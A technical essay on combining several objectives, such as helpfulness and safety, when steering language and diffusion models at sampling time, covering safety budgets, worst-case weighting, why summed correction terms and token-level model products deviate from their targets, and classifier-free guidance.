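In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each response its own safety budget and subtract each token's safety cost from it as the model writes. Once the budget runs out, the penalty is infinite in theory and very large in practice. Costs are never negative, so harmless text later in the response cannot restore any of the budget. They prove that the ideal solution stays within budget with probability one, provided that a solution with a finite penalty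 exists.

Their working system, InferenceGuard, approximates this solution. It samples several continuations, uses a small network to predict which will finish within the safety limit, and keeps the most promising. It kept 91% of responses within the limit for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Competing methods that subtracted a weighted safety penalty were often reasonably safe on average, but all of them broke the limit on some responses. They were also too cautious when an answer was already safe, which lowered their rewards. ARGS, one of these methods, could produce safe answers, but mostly by keeping them very short.

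A hard limit makes errors in the safety model more serious. If the model wrongly flags a good answer, that answer is rejected however helpful it is. If it misses a harmful one, the limit has no effect. A strict rule in training also may not produce strict behaviour. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained models on pairs of responses, counting the more helpful one as better if both were safe and the safer one as better otherwise. On three base models, both a preference model and GPT-4o rated the results less harmless than those of Safe-RLHF, which limits average harm during training, although scores from a toxicity classifier contradicted this on two of the three.

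### Raising the worst-served objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, have the algorithm choose the weights, so that no objective falls far behind. Their method, RMOD, treats generation as a game. One player chooses the weights to make the weighted reward as low as possible, and the other chooses the distribution over the next block of text to make it as high as possible, with a penalty on drift. For any fixed weights, the best distribution is the familiar exponential formula, applied to each block's expected future reward. The game therefore reduces to finding the weights that minimise

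$$\log \sum_z p_0(z)\,\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_i w_i V_i(z)\Big)$$

Here z is a possible next block, p<sub>0</sub>(z) is the base model's probability of it, V<sub>i</sub>(z) is the expected final reward on objective i after adding it, and λ sets the overall strength. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The function is convex, so a standard iterative search can find the minimum. At the minimum, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected reward, and any objective with zero weight has an expected reward at least as high.

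In practice, RMOD samples 16 blocks of 16 tokens, estimates the rewards with trained networks, finds the weights, and keeps the block with the highest weighted reward. This takes 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same procedure with fixed weights and 0.32 for the base model alone. Most of the extra time goes to sampling and scoring the blocks, and choosing the weights adds less than 5%.

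Son and colleagues tested RMOD on three datasets with a base model of 2 billion parameters. To measure worst-case performance, they counted how often the lowest of a response's rewards beat the lowest reward of the base model's response to the same prompt. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, RMOD improved this win rate over other methods by up to 20%. On another with five objectives, weighting them equally improved the rest at the expense of safety, whereas RMOD improved safety. The gap was much smaller when GPT-4o judged helpfulness and harmlessness on the first dataset, with win rates of 59.1% for RMOD and 57.6% for equal weights. This 1.5-point difference is about the size of the sampling error for that dataset's 1,024 test prompts.

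Maximising the lowest reward requires the developer to decide what counts as equally good on different objectives. Adding 10 to every safety score has no effect on an ordinary product distribution, but it could make RMOD give safety almost no weight. Son and colleagues normalised the rewards in their five-objective test, so "equally good" meant equally far above the average response. A developer may not regard average safety as equivalent to average style. RMOD can also put most of the weight on an objective that is hard to improve. The weights are nearly equal when λ is small and concentrate on the objective with the lowest reward as λ increases.

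### The alternatives on one example

The table shows how the probabilities in the four-response example change under each rule, supposing again that sampling is perfect.

| Response | Original target | Veto on blunt answer | Limit on average safety | Worst-served objective | Log-sigmoid rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt full answer | 0.19 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Careful full answer | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
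| Refusal | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Joke | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The limit requires the average safety reward to be at least as high as the careful answer's, which takes a safety weight of about 1.45. The blunt answer still has a probability of 8%, because refusals raise the average enough to offset it. To improve the worst-served objective, we can leave the style weight at 1 and divide a total weight of 2 between helpfulness and safety. In the original target, the average reward is 0.76 for helpfulness and 0.40 for safety. Shifting weight to safety brings both to 0.59, but also makes refusals more common.

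The log-sigmoid column uses a reference with a factor of 1 on every objective. The transformed factors are closer together, so with β unchanged the blunt answer would rise to 26%. The column therefore uses a smaller β, chosen to give the same KL divergence from the base model as the original target. Wang and colleagues also needed a smaller drift penalty to reach the same divergence with transformed rewards.

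All of these rules measure drift by KL divergence, but Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that there is no standard measure of closeness, and that a different measure gives a different target. The Wasserstein distance, for example, depends on how far outputs have to move. A developer using it starts with an output of the base model and searches for one with a higher reward after subtracting a penalty for the distance between the two. Unlike a sample from a product, the result can be an image that the base model would never generate. Moitra and colleagues show that the search is efficient for some kinds of reward, including concave ones.

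### Conflict of objectives

Sometimes no available output does well on every objective. No sampler can remove such a *conflict of objectives*. Son and colleagues mention that some prompts in their helpfulness and harmlessness data ask for insults or private information. A response that supplies them is harmful, but a refusal does not give the user what they asked for. A request for a workout routine in the same dataset has no such conflict.

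Removing the careful answer from the four-response example creates a conflict. A perfect sampler would then return the blunt answer 44% of the time, the refusal 44% and the joke 11%. A veto on the blunt answer leaves 80% refusals and 20% jokes. If the developer also rules out responses with a helpfulness factor below 1, only the joke is left. If the joke fails one more requirement, every response has a weight of 0 and the target no longer exists. Strict limits therefore make a conflict obvious, whereas a weighted sum still gives a target however badly the objectives conflict.

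The word "available" matters because the conflict depends on the base model. A careful answer may be possible but unavailable because the base model never, or almost never, produces it. A better base model or further training could remove the conflict without any change to the rewards.

A negative correlation between rewards does not prove that the objectives conflict. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness were negatively correlated across the base model's responses, yet some responses scored above the median on both. Correction terms can also oppose each other at some step of generation even though a good finished output exists. A falling worst-case reward does not prove conflict either. Son and colleagues found that it fell as they increased the number of objectives to ten, for both RMOD and equal weights, but the lowest of ten rewards is usually lower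 than the lowest of two even when the objectives don't conflict.

A developer can look for a conflict without using correction terms by generating many complete responses with the base model, scoring them on every objective, and weighting each in proportion to its combined factor. The weighted collection approximates the product distribution, though it can miss good responses that are very rare. If no response is good on every objective, the likely cause is the rewards or the base model. If balanced responses have most of the weight but the steered model seldom produces them, the fault is in the correction terms or the sampler.

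## Why correction terms stop adding up partway through a sample

The objectives' log-factors can simply be added once an output is finished, but before then each term has to be a prediction of how the output will turn out, and predictions for separate objectives generally can't be combined by adding them. This is true even if every prediction is perfect, so we can assume for now that a developer can compute each objective's term exactly and without extra computation.

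### The exact correction

Take two objectives whose rewards r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> already include their weights, and let x be a partial sample, such as the first half of a response. If the base model finishes x many times without steering, the average exponentiated reward of the completions y is

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(r_1(y) + r_2(y)\big) \,\big|\, x\big]$$

The exact correction is log h(x). A language model follows it by multiplying each candidate token's base probability by h of the text with that token added, then rescaling. The average of h over the next tokens equals h of the current text, so rescaling means dividing by h(x):

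$$p(\text{token} \mid x) = p_0(\text{token} \mid x)\,\frac{h(x + \text{token})}{h(x)}$$

Multiplying the steps for a whole response shows that this gives the product distribution. Every intermediate h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. This leaves p<sub>0</sub>(y) times the exponentiated reward of y, divided by h of the empty text. That h is the average exponentiated reward over everything the base model might write, which is Z.

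Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *DiMOS* for masked diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and reveal its tokens step by step. For images, the sampler adds a multiple of the gradient of log h to each denoising step. Dandapanthula and Boffi point out that this is exact only if the starting noise is independent of the finished image. Otherwise, the sampler must also reweight the starting noise.

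The function h is also called Doob's h-function or the soft value function, and *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls it the optimal "twist". *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes every method of conditioning a diffusion model as a way of approximating h or the gradient of its logarithm.

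These correction terms may be impractical to compute exactly. Moitra and colleagues cite a proof that sampling from the target can be intractable even for a single reward that is a negative quadratic along one direction. A fast way to compute the exact correction would make that sampling easy, so no fast method can work for every model and reward unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms.

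### What separate terms leave out

A developer who adds terms does not compute h. The developer computes one average per objective and adds the logarithms. Write F for exp(r<sub>1</sub>) and G for exp(r<sub>2</sub>), the two factors of a finished output. Their covariance, given the partial sample, is the average of (F − average F) × (G − average G) over the completions. Expanding the brackets gives

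$$\mathbb{E}[FG \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid x]\;\mathbb{E}[G \mid x] + \mathrm{Cov}(F, G \mid x)$$

The left-hand side is h(x). Taking logarithms,

$$\log h(x) = \log \mathbb{E}[F \mid x] + \log \mathbb{E}[G \mid x] + \log \rho(x), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[FG \mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[F \mid x]\;\mathbb{E}[G \mid x]}$$

The developer adds the first two terms but not the third. Neither of the first two contains enough information to calculate the third, because it depends on whether the *same* completions do well on both objectives.

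Even if the covariance is not zero, omitting the missing term is harmless when ρ is the same for every candidate token, because a common factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized. If ρ differs between two candidate tokens, the summed terms give them the wrong relative probabilities. In a diffusion model, the corresponding condition is that ρ does not depend on the noisy image, so the gradient of log ρ is zero.

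The correction terms add correctly only at the end of generation, when there is nothing left to average over and ρ equals 1. By then, a language model has already sampled its tokens with the wrong probabilities, so the correct sum comes too late to fix the output.

The correction terms stop adding up because the exact correction averages exponentiated rewards, or factors. The average of r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> is the average of r<sub>1</sub> plus the average of r<sub>2</sub>, but a sampler that follows average rewards doesn't apply the exact correction. For example, if a partial response is equally likely to end with a factor of 9 or a factor of 1, the exact correction uses the average factor, 5. Averaging the rewards first and then exponentiating gives 3.

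### A case where the sum prefers the wrong branch

Suppose a user again asks about combining two medicines, and the base model is equally likely to start with either of two openings. After the first opening, half the completions are blunt answers with a helpfulness factor of 4 and a safety factor of 0.25. The other half are refusals with a helpfulness factor of 0.25 and a safety factor of 4. After the second opening, every completion is a careful answer with a factor of 2 for both.

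| | First opening | Second opening |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness factor | 2.125 | 2 |
| Average safety factor | 2.125 | 2 |
| Product of the averages (summed terms) | 4.52 | 4 |
| Average of the products (exact correction) | 1 | 4 |
| ρ | 0.22 | 1 |

The sum of the terms is higher for the first opening, although every completion of it is worse than every completion of the second. Each term is correct for its own objective, since the first opening has the higher average helpfulness factor, from the blunt answers, and the higher average safety factor, from the refusals. But no single response has both, so adding the terms overrates the first opening.

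The effect on finished responses is striking. The last two columns double both weights, which squares every factor.

| Response | Base model | Summed terms | Target | Summed terms, weights doubled | Target, weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer or refusal | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Careful answer | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Steering for both helpfulness and safety produces fewer careful answers than not steering. A developer could misread this as a sign that the steering is too weak or that the two objectives conflict. Increasing the weights would make the result much worse, and the objectives don't conflict, since careful answers do well on both and the base model writes them half the time.

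The error can also go the other way. If half the completions had a factor of 4 on both objectives and half had 0.25 on both, the product of the averages would still be 4.52, but the average of the products would be 8.03. Summing the terms therefore overrates openings that lead to responses good on some objectives but bad on others, and underrates openings whose best completions are good on all of them.

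With strict pass-or-fail requirements, which give factors of 1 or 0, the identity reduces to the fact that the chance of passing two tests is not generally the product of the separate chances. Suppose that after one opening, half the completions pass only the helpfulness test and the other half pass only the safety test. The product of the separate chances is 0.25, but the chance of passing both is zero. After another opening, 20% of completions pass both tests and the rest fail both, so the product is only 0.04. Summing the correction terms therefore favors the first opening by about six to one, even though no later step can then produce a response that passes both tests.

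Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it scores only finished outputs. A token-by-token method can avoid it by completing the output for each candidate token and scoring all the objectives on that same completion. DiMOS, a method from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, does this for DNA, protein and RNA design. It fills in the rest of the sequence for each candidate token, computes one joint reward for all the requirements, and uses that reward to choose among the candidates. In six tasks it had the highest share of sequences that met every requirement, up to 1.98 times that of the best competing method on DNA and protein. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from joint scoring, because DiMOS also searches differently. Joint scoring is also less convenient than using separate terms, because the developer has to recompute the joint average for each set of objectives and weights,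 and can't store an average for safety and combine it later with any other objective.

### Adding noise and multiplying in the wrong order

Du and colleagues made the corresponding argument for diffusion models. At each noise level, the usual sampler needs the score of the target *with that much noise added to it*. If the target is the product of two models' distributions, q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, and n(x|y) is the probability density for noise to turn the clean image y into x, the sampler needs

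$$\nabla \log \int q_1(y)\,q_2(y)\,n(x \mid y)\,dy$$

Adding the two models' scores gives instead

$$\nabla \log \int q_1(y)\,n(x \mid y)\,dy \;+\; \nabla \log \int q_2(y)\,n(x \mid y)\,dy$$

The first formula multiplies the distributions and then adds noise, while the second adds noise to each distribution before multiplying. The results differ because the integral of a product is not the product of the integrals, just as an average of products is not the product of the averages. Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) note in *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* that the product form strictly holds only at zero noise.

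Including the base model does not fix this. Suppose that q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> are the base model conditioned on two attributes, and the developer adds their scores and subtracts the base model's score once to avoid counting it twice. The result is the base score plus the gradients of log E[F|x] and log E[G|x], but it still lacks the gradient of log ρ. Here F and G are the probabilities of the two attributes given the clean image.

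We can calculate the size of the error when the two models are one-dimensional bell curves with variance 1 and means a and −a. Their plain product is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance v raises that variance to 0.5 + v, so the sampler needs the score −x/(0.5 + v), which equals −2x/(1 + 2v). But each model's own noised distribution has variance 1 + v, so their scores sum to −2x/(1 + v).

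| Noise variance | Score needed | Summed scores | Summed ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2x | −2x | 1 |
| 1 | −0.67x | −x | 1.5 |
| 9 | −0.11x | −0.2x | 1.9 |

With strong noise, the sum pulls towards the centre almost twice as hard as it should, because both noised models are then mostly noise and multiplying them counts that noise twice. The separation a has dropped out of both formulas, so the error is just as large when the two models are identical, and disagreement between them isn't the cause.

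These errors accumulate as the sampler removes the noise. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, moves x by δ/2 times the score when it lowers the noise variance v by a small amount δ. With the correct score, x shrinks in proportion to the square root of 0.5 + v. With the summed scores, it shrinks in proportion to 1 + v, so going from v = 9 to v = 0 divides every x by 10 and the variance by 100. If the sampler starts from the correct noised distribution, with variance 9.5, it ends with variance 0.095 instead of the correct 0.5. Starting with more noise makes this worse, because the sampler spends longer using scores that are nearly twice as strong as they should be. If it starts at v = 99, the final variance is only about 0.01.

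A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, as in the denoising formula given earlier, uses the same summed scores but ends at about 0.33. The noise restores some of the spread that the excessive pull removed. Both samplers would end at 0.5 with the correct scores, so the error depends on the sampler as well as the scores.

In this example, the summed scores are exactly the scores of a bell curve with variance (1 + v)/2, which reaches the right value of 0.5 when the noise is gone. Du and colleagues observe that, in general, the summed scores are those of the noised models' products, which form a smooth sequence of distributions ending at the desired product. The usual sampler doesn't follow that sequence because it is designed for one in which each distribution is the next one with a little more noise added. They therefore keep the summed scores and change the sampler. Three years later,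 in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, Mattar and Freedman (2026) still say that a correction is needed because simply summing scores gives biased samples.

### Turning up a single objective

Adding fails even for one objective if its weight is not the one for which the developer computed its term. Doubling a weight squares the factor, so the exact correction becomes log E[F²|x]. The usual shortcut is to double the old term, which gives 2 log E[F|x]. This is the same as adding a second copy of the objective, and the covariance in the identity becomes a variance:

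$$\mathbb{E}[F^2 \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid x]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F \mid x)$$

Because a variance is never negative, doubling the term never overvalues a partial sample. It undervalues the sample whenever the outcome is still uncertain, and the shortfall relative to E[F|x]² is greatest where the factor varies most relative to its average. Adjustable weights are the main attraction of steering at sampling time, but only one setting of the weight uses the term as computed.

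For guidance towards a class of images, that setting is a weight of 1, where Bayes' rule makes the corrected score exact. Developers nearly always use larger weights. With weight λ, their nominal target is the base probability times p(class|image)<sup>λ</sup>. Most current image generators use classifier-free guidance, which obtains the correction term by multiplying the difference between a network's scores with and without the label by λ. The same argument applies to this method.

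In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that guidance with larger weights misses its nominal target even when the scores are perfect. Their simplest example has two classes that never overlap, so every possible clean output belongs to the chosen class with probability 1 or 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing, so the nominal target is the same for every positive weight. But as the weight increased, the samples moved towards the edge of the chosen class farthest from the other class.

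The variance identity explains why. A noisy sample may still be equally likely to end up in either class. Since F is 1 or 0, F² equals F, so the exact correction still gives that sample a value of 0.5 after the weight doubles, whereas doubling the term gives it 0.25. Doubling the term therefore steers the sampler away from noisy samples that might belong to the other class and toward the outputs that are hardest to confuse with it, even though all members of the class are equally good.

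Chidambaram and colleagues proved how large this effect is for the deterministic sampler in two cases. When the two classes are spread over separate intervals on either side of zero, nearly all samples end close to the far end of the chosen interval once the weight is large. When the classes are overlapping bell curves with variance 1 and means of 1 and −1, nearly all samples end farther from zero than roughly the square root of the weight. The nominal target also moves outwards in the second case, but only as the logarithm of the weight.

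*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) works out an example in which every distribution stays a bell curve centred on 0 and only the variance changes. The base model has variance 2, and the model given the label has variance 1.

| Guidance weight | Variance of nominal target | Deterministic sampler | Sampler with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
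| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.008 | 0.13 |

The general formulas are 2/(λ + 1) for the target, 2<sup>1−λ</sup> for the deterministic sampler and (2 − 2<sup>2−2λ</sup>)/(2λ − 1) for the sampler with fresh noise. The row for weight 2 also gives the result of combining two attributes whose models are identical and correctly subtracting the base score once. The errors there are smaller than in the plain product, because the noise no longer counts twice, but they are not zero.

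Missing the nominal target may not matter to someone who only wants a good picture. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that without guidance, image models usually produce incoherent pictures that do not follow the prompt, and that guidance greatly improves them. A developer who chose weights to set a particular trade-off between objectives has more reason to care, because the outputs will follow a different one.

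### What guidance samples instead

Several papers have since described the distribution that guidance does produce. Bradley and Nakkiran showed that, in the limit of very small steps, guidance with fresh noise at weight λ is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary denoising step for the model with the label, at weight 1, and a random step towards the product of the noised distributions, at weight 2λ − 1. When λ is 3, the two steps have weights 1 and 5, and neither step is directed at the nominal target.

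For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula:

$$p_{\text{sampled}}(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\,p(\text{class} \mid x)^{\lambda}\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(\lambda-1)\,D(x)\big)$$

D(x) is the squared difference between the scores with and without the label, multiplied by the rate at which noise is being removed and summed over the path the sampler takes to x. A guidance weight above 1 therefore penalises outputs whose paths pass through regions where the two scores differ greatly. In the bell-curve example, the difference grows with distance from the centre, which explains why the samples bunch near the centre.

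The penalty disappears if λ is 0 or 1. It also has no effect if the difference between the scores is the same everywhere at each noise level, because D(x) is then the same for every output and cancels in the rescaling. This happens with the reward equal to x, which moved a bell curve to the right without changing its shape. Doubling its weight moves the curve twice as far, and the scores are right at every noise level. Jiang and Ma checked the formula on a toy model with known scores, and the samples closely matched it.

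The failure also occurs without Gaussian noise. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) examines models that hide and reveal tokens instead of adding noise to numbers. In its worked example, the samples differ from the nominal target at every guidance weight above the one given by Bayes' rule. When the weight is only slightly above that value, the samples stay close to the distribution of the class itself.

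Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, represented a class containing several distinct kinds of image by several bell curves at equal distances from a centre. They represented the base model by a single bell curve at that centre, because image models without a label tend to be cruder than those with one. In this setting, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of image and concentrates samples around the one image that the sampler would produce if it started with no noise. They also proved that this concentration does not shrink the samples to a single point, however large the guidance weight.

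They tested the prediction on a large text-to-image model with prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two kinds at weight 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated pictures from 512 random starts per prompt and measured the share that matched the kind produced by a start with most of its noise removed. That share grew with the weight, but some pictures of the other kind usually remained. The prompts did not ask for either kind, so the shift is a side effect of the sampling method.

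The size of these distortions in high dimensions is less clear. Mirafzali and Marinescu report that for mixtures of bell curves, the distortions vanish as the dimension grows, provided the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially. They persist when there are exponentially many classes, and they remain in every dimension when the classes form a continuum. Text prompts can vary almost without limit, so text-to-image generation is probably closer to the continuum case than to one with a short list of labels.

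## Combining language models by token and by whole response

A developer who has a tuned language model for each objective can combine the models during generation. At each step, every model computes its next-token probabilities. The software raises each model's probabilities to the power of the weight assigned to that model, multiplies them across models, rescales the products to sum to one and samples a token. Multi-objective decoding and GenARM both use some form of this *token-level product*. The target is the *response-level product*, which multiplies the models' probabilities for whole responses and rescales once.

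A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the two rules multiply the same numbers. They differ only in when they rescale, but this gives different distributions over responses.

### The factor for the future

Let x be the text so far, v a candidate next token and c a continuation that finishes the response. For two models with weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, the token-level product is

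$$q_{\text{token}}(v \mid x) = \frac{p_1(v \mid x)^{w_1}\, p_2(v \mid x)^{w_2}}{S(x)}$$

where S(x) is the sum of the numerator over all candidate tokens.

A sampler can also draw from the response-level product one token at a time, if it has the right next-token probabilities. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, prove that this is true of any distribution over finite texts. The probability of v is the total probability of all responses that begin with x and then v, divided by the total for all responses that begin with x. For the response-level product, this gives

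$$q_{\text{response}}(v \mid x) \;\propto\; p_1(v \mid x)^{w_1}\, p_2(v \mid x)^{w_2}\; f(x+v)$$

$$f(x+v) = \sum_c p_1(c \mid x+v)^{w_1}\, p_2(c \mid x+v)^{w_2}$$

The models' probabilities for x are the same for every candidate token, so they cancel. This leaves the token-level product times f, a factor that accounts for future tokens. Token-level decoding omits f, much as summed correction terms omit the covariance between objectives.

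If the weights are positive and sum to one, each term of f is a weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities for one continuation. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and the arithmetic means sum to one over all continuations. So f is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the models' distributions over continuations are identical. It shrinks as the distributions diverge and reaches 0 if no continuation is possible under both models.

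Token-level decoding accounts for disagreement about the next token but ignores disagreement about later ones. Including this later disagreement, f, would require summing over every possible continuation, and Cotterell and colleagues note that no general-purpose algorithm can compute such sums.

### Two models that part ways later

Suppose one model is tuned for helpfulness and the other for safety, with a weight of ½ each. Both models give openings A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, the helpfulness model gives dosage instructions a probability of 0.9 and a refusal 0.1, while the safety model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both models give each of two careful answers a probability of 0.5.

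| Response | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Token-level product | Response-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then instructions | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| A, then refusal | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| B, then first careful answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| B, then second careful answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

After A, the geometric mean for each ending is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so f is 0.6. After B, f is 1. The response-level product therefore chooses A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1), or 37.5%. Token-level decoding chooses A half the time, because both models give A a probability of 0.5. It then rescales the endings' scores from 0.3 each to 0.5 each, which removes the effect of the models' disagreement. As a result, half of its responses have an ending to which either the helpfulness model or the safety model gives a low probability.

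Looking one token further ahead would fix this example if each ending were a single token, but real disagreements can start much later and last much longer. If the models split in the same way at five successive tokens after A, f falls to 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 0.08. The response-level product then chooses A 7% of the time, or 0.6% with ten such tokens, while the token-level figure stays at 50% in both cases.

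Disagreement about later tokens does not make the two rules differ if it is equally large after every candidate token. If the models also split 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 after B, f is 0.6 for both openings and cancels, and both rules choose A half the time.

The software can measure the error after the fact, because it has to compute S(x) at every step anyway. Multiplying the token-level probabilities along a response gives

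$$q_{\text{token}}(y) = \frac{p_1(y)^{w_1}\, p_2(y)^{w_2}}{S_1 S_2 \cdots S_T}$$

where S<sub>t</sub> is the sum at step t and T is the number of steps. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same identity for a single model. The two rules give the same distribution only if the product of the sums is the same for every possible response.

In the example, the sums are 1 and 0.6 for responses that begin with A, and 1 and 1 for those that begin with B. Weighting each finished response by the product of its sums restores the 37.5%. Sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many partial samples in parallel, applies these weights as it goes.

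### Dead ends

A hard constraint shows the same error in an extreme form. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023), Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had a language model continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. The usual method, masking, removes every token that would immediately break the rule. It produced text such as "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", where the rule forbids the natural ending of the last word.

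The constraint acts like a second model whose factor is 1 for permitted text and 0 for all other text. The factor f is then the chance that the unconstrained base model would finish the response without breaking the rule. This chance is very low after "mortg", but masking checks only whether the text so far breaks the rule. With sequential Monte Carlo, Lew and colleagues obtained fluent text made of short words, beginning "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

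*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) extends this to constraints that give graded scores. The factor f is then the average score over the base model's continuations, which is the function h from the exact correction.

### Weights that do not sum to one

If the weights sum to more than one, f no longer measures only agreement between the models. It also falls when many continuations are plausible, even if the models assign them the same probabilities.

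The simplest case is a single model with a weight α above 1. Applying the weight to each token is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/α. Applying it to whole responses gives the power distribution, which researchers use to get better reasoning from a model without training it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that the two methods differ. The power distribution favours tokens with a few likely continuations, while low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many less likely ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the factor that separates them, which is the one-model version of f.

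A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), constructs a two-token case of this kind. For example, suppose α is 2, token A has probability 0.4 and one possible ending, and token B has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, so that each full response starting with B has probability 0.06. Low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it chooses A 31% of the time. The power distribution weights A by 0.4² and B by 10 × 0.06², so it chooses A 82% of the time. Sampling accurately from the power distribution is hard even with one model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers fail to do so with realistic amounts of computation.

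When some weights are negative, f can exceed 1 even if the weights sum to one. The sum of two rewards, for example, requires a weight of 1 for each of two tuned models and −1 for the base model. Suppose the base model gives two endings a probability of 0.5 each. If one tuned model changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 and the other changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, f is 0.36. If both change them to 0.9 and 0.1, f is 1.64. If the tuning is perfect, f equals the ratio ρ from the covariance identity, so dropping f causes the same errors as adding correction terms.

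### Physicists and authors

Chan and colleagues compared the two rules directly in their GPT-2 test about a favourite physicist and a favourite author, which they adapted from Lew and colleagues. They generated the 200 completions with a beam search, which extends the most promising partial texts, and ranked those texts by the token-level product. They then scored every completion under both rules.

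The response-level product correlated at 0.958 with GPT-2's probabilities under a joint prompt for a physicist and author. The token-level product's correlation was 0.090, which is not significantly different from zero.

Compared with the response-level product, the token-level product gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Chan and colleagues explain that the token-level product favours tokens that are likely under both prompts at each step. Words such as "a" and "my" can follow either prompt, so they get a high probability as the first token, even though no single completion that begins with them is very likely.

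This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. Suppose that, under both prompts, "a" has probability 0.05 and "Carl" has probability 0.01, that "Sagan" always follows "Carl", and that "a" has 100 equally likely endings, including "great guy".

| Rule | How much likelier "Carl Sagan" is than "a great guy" |
|---|---|
| Response-level product, weights 1 and 1 | 400 times |
| Token-level product, weights 1 and 1 | 4 times |
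| Either product, weights ½ and ½ | 20 times |

With weights of 1, the sum S after "a" is the chance that independent samples from the two prompts would have the same ending, which is 1 in 100. The token-level product divides by S, which makes "a great guy" 100 times likelier relative to "Carl Sagan". After "Carl", S is 1, so "Carl Sagan" gets no boost.

The two prompts never disagree in this example, so the two rules would give identical results with weights of ½. Chan and colleagues multiplied the raw probabilities, which gives each prompt a weight of 1. Their result therefore combines the effect of disagreement between the prompts with the effect of the wide choice of endings after a word like "a", and the two can't be separated. With weights that sum to one, only the effect of disagreement should appear.

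The test has other limits. The joint prompt reflects only a small model's interpretation of the phrase "physicist and author". A completion that is unlikely after almost any prompt will score low under both the response-level product and the joint prompt, which raises their correlation whether or not the product captures the intersection. Comparing the joint prompt with only one of the original prompts would help to separate these explanations. The beam search also selected completions with high token-level scores, which would have lowered the token-level correlation if those scores varied little as a result. Normalising over only 200 completions does not affect the correlations, because it multiplies every response-level score by the same constant.

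The large gap between the correlations is good evidence that the two rules can rank the same completions very differently, but weaker evidence about how much this matters for longer responses or for objectives such as safety.

### Results on tasks with correct answers

Chan and colleagues also tested products on longer outputs, using Llama, Qwen and Phi models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they combined two prompts for the same model, giving each a weight of one half, and approximated the response-level product with ten partial samples in parallel. They used 100 problems per task and measured the percentage of the samples' total weight on correct answers. Each cell below gives this percentage for the better prompt, then for the product.

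| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| Writing JSON to a specification | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
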